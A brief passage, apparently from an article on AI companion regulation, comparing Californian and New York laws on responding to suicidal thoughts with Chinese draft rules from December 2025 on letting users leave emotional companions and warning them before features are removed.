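The Californian and New York laws leave a similar gap. Both require a response to suicidal thoughts, but neither requires Marek to give Ines good advice about Ana or covers how a company should end a relationship it has sold. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 address such endings more directly. They would require companies to make it easy to leave an emotional companion and to handle the removal of features properly, for example by warning users in advance.
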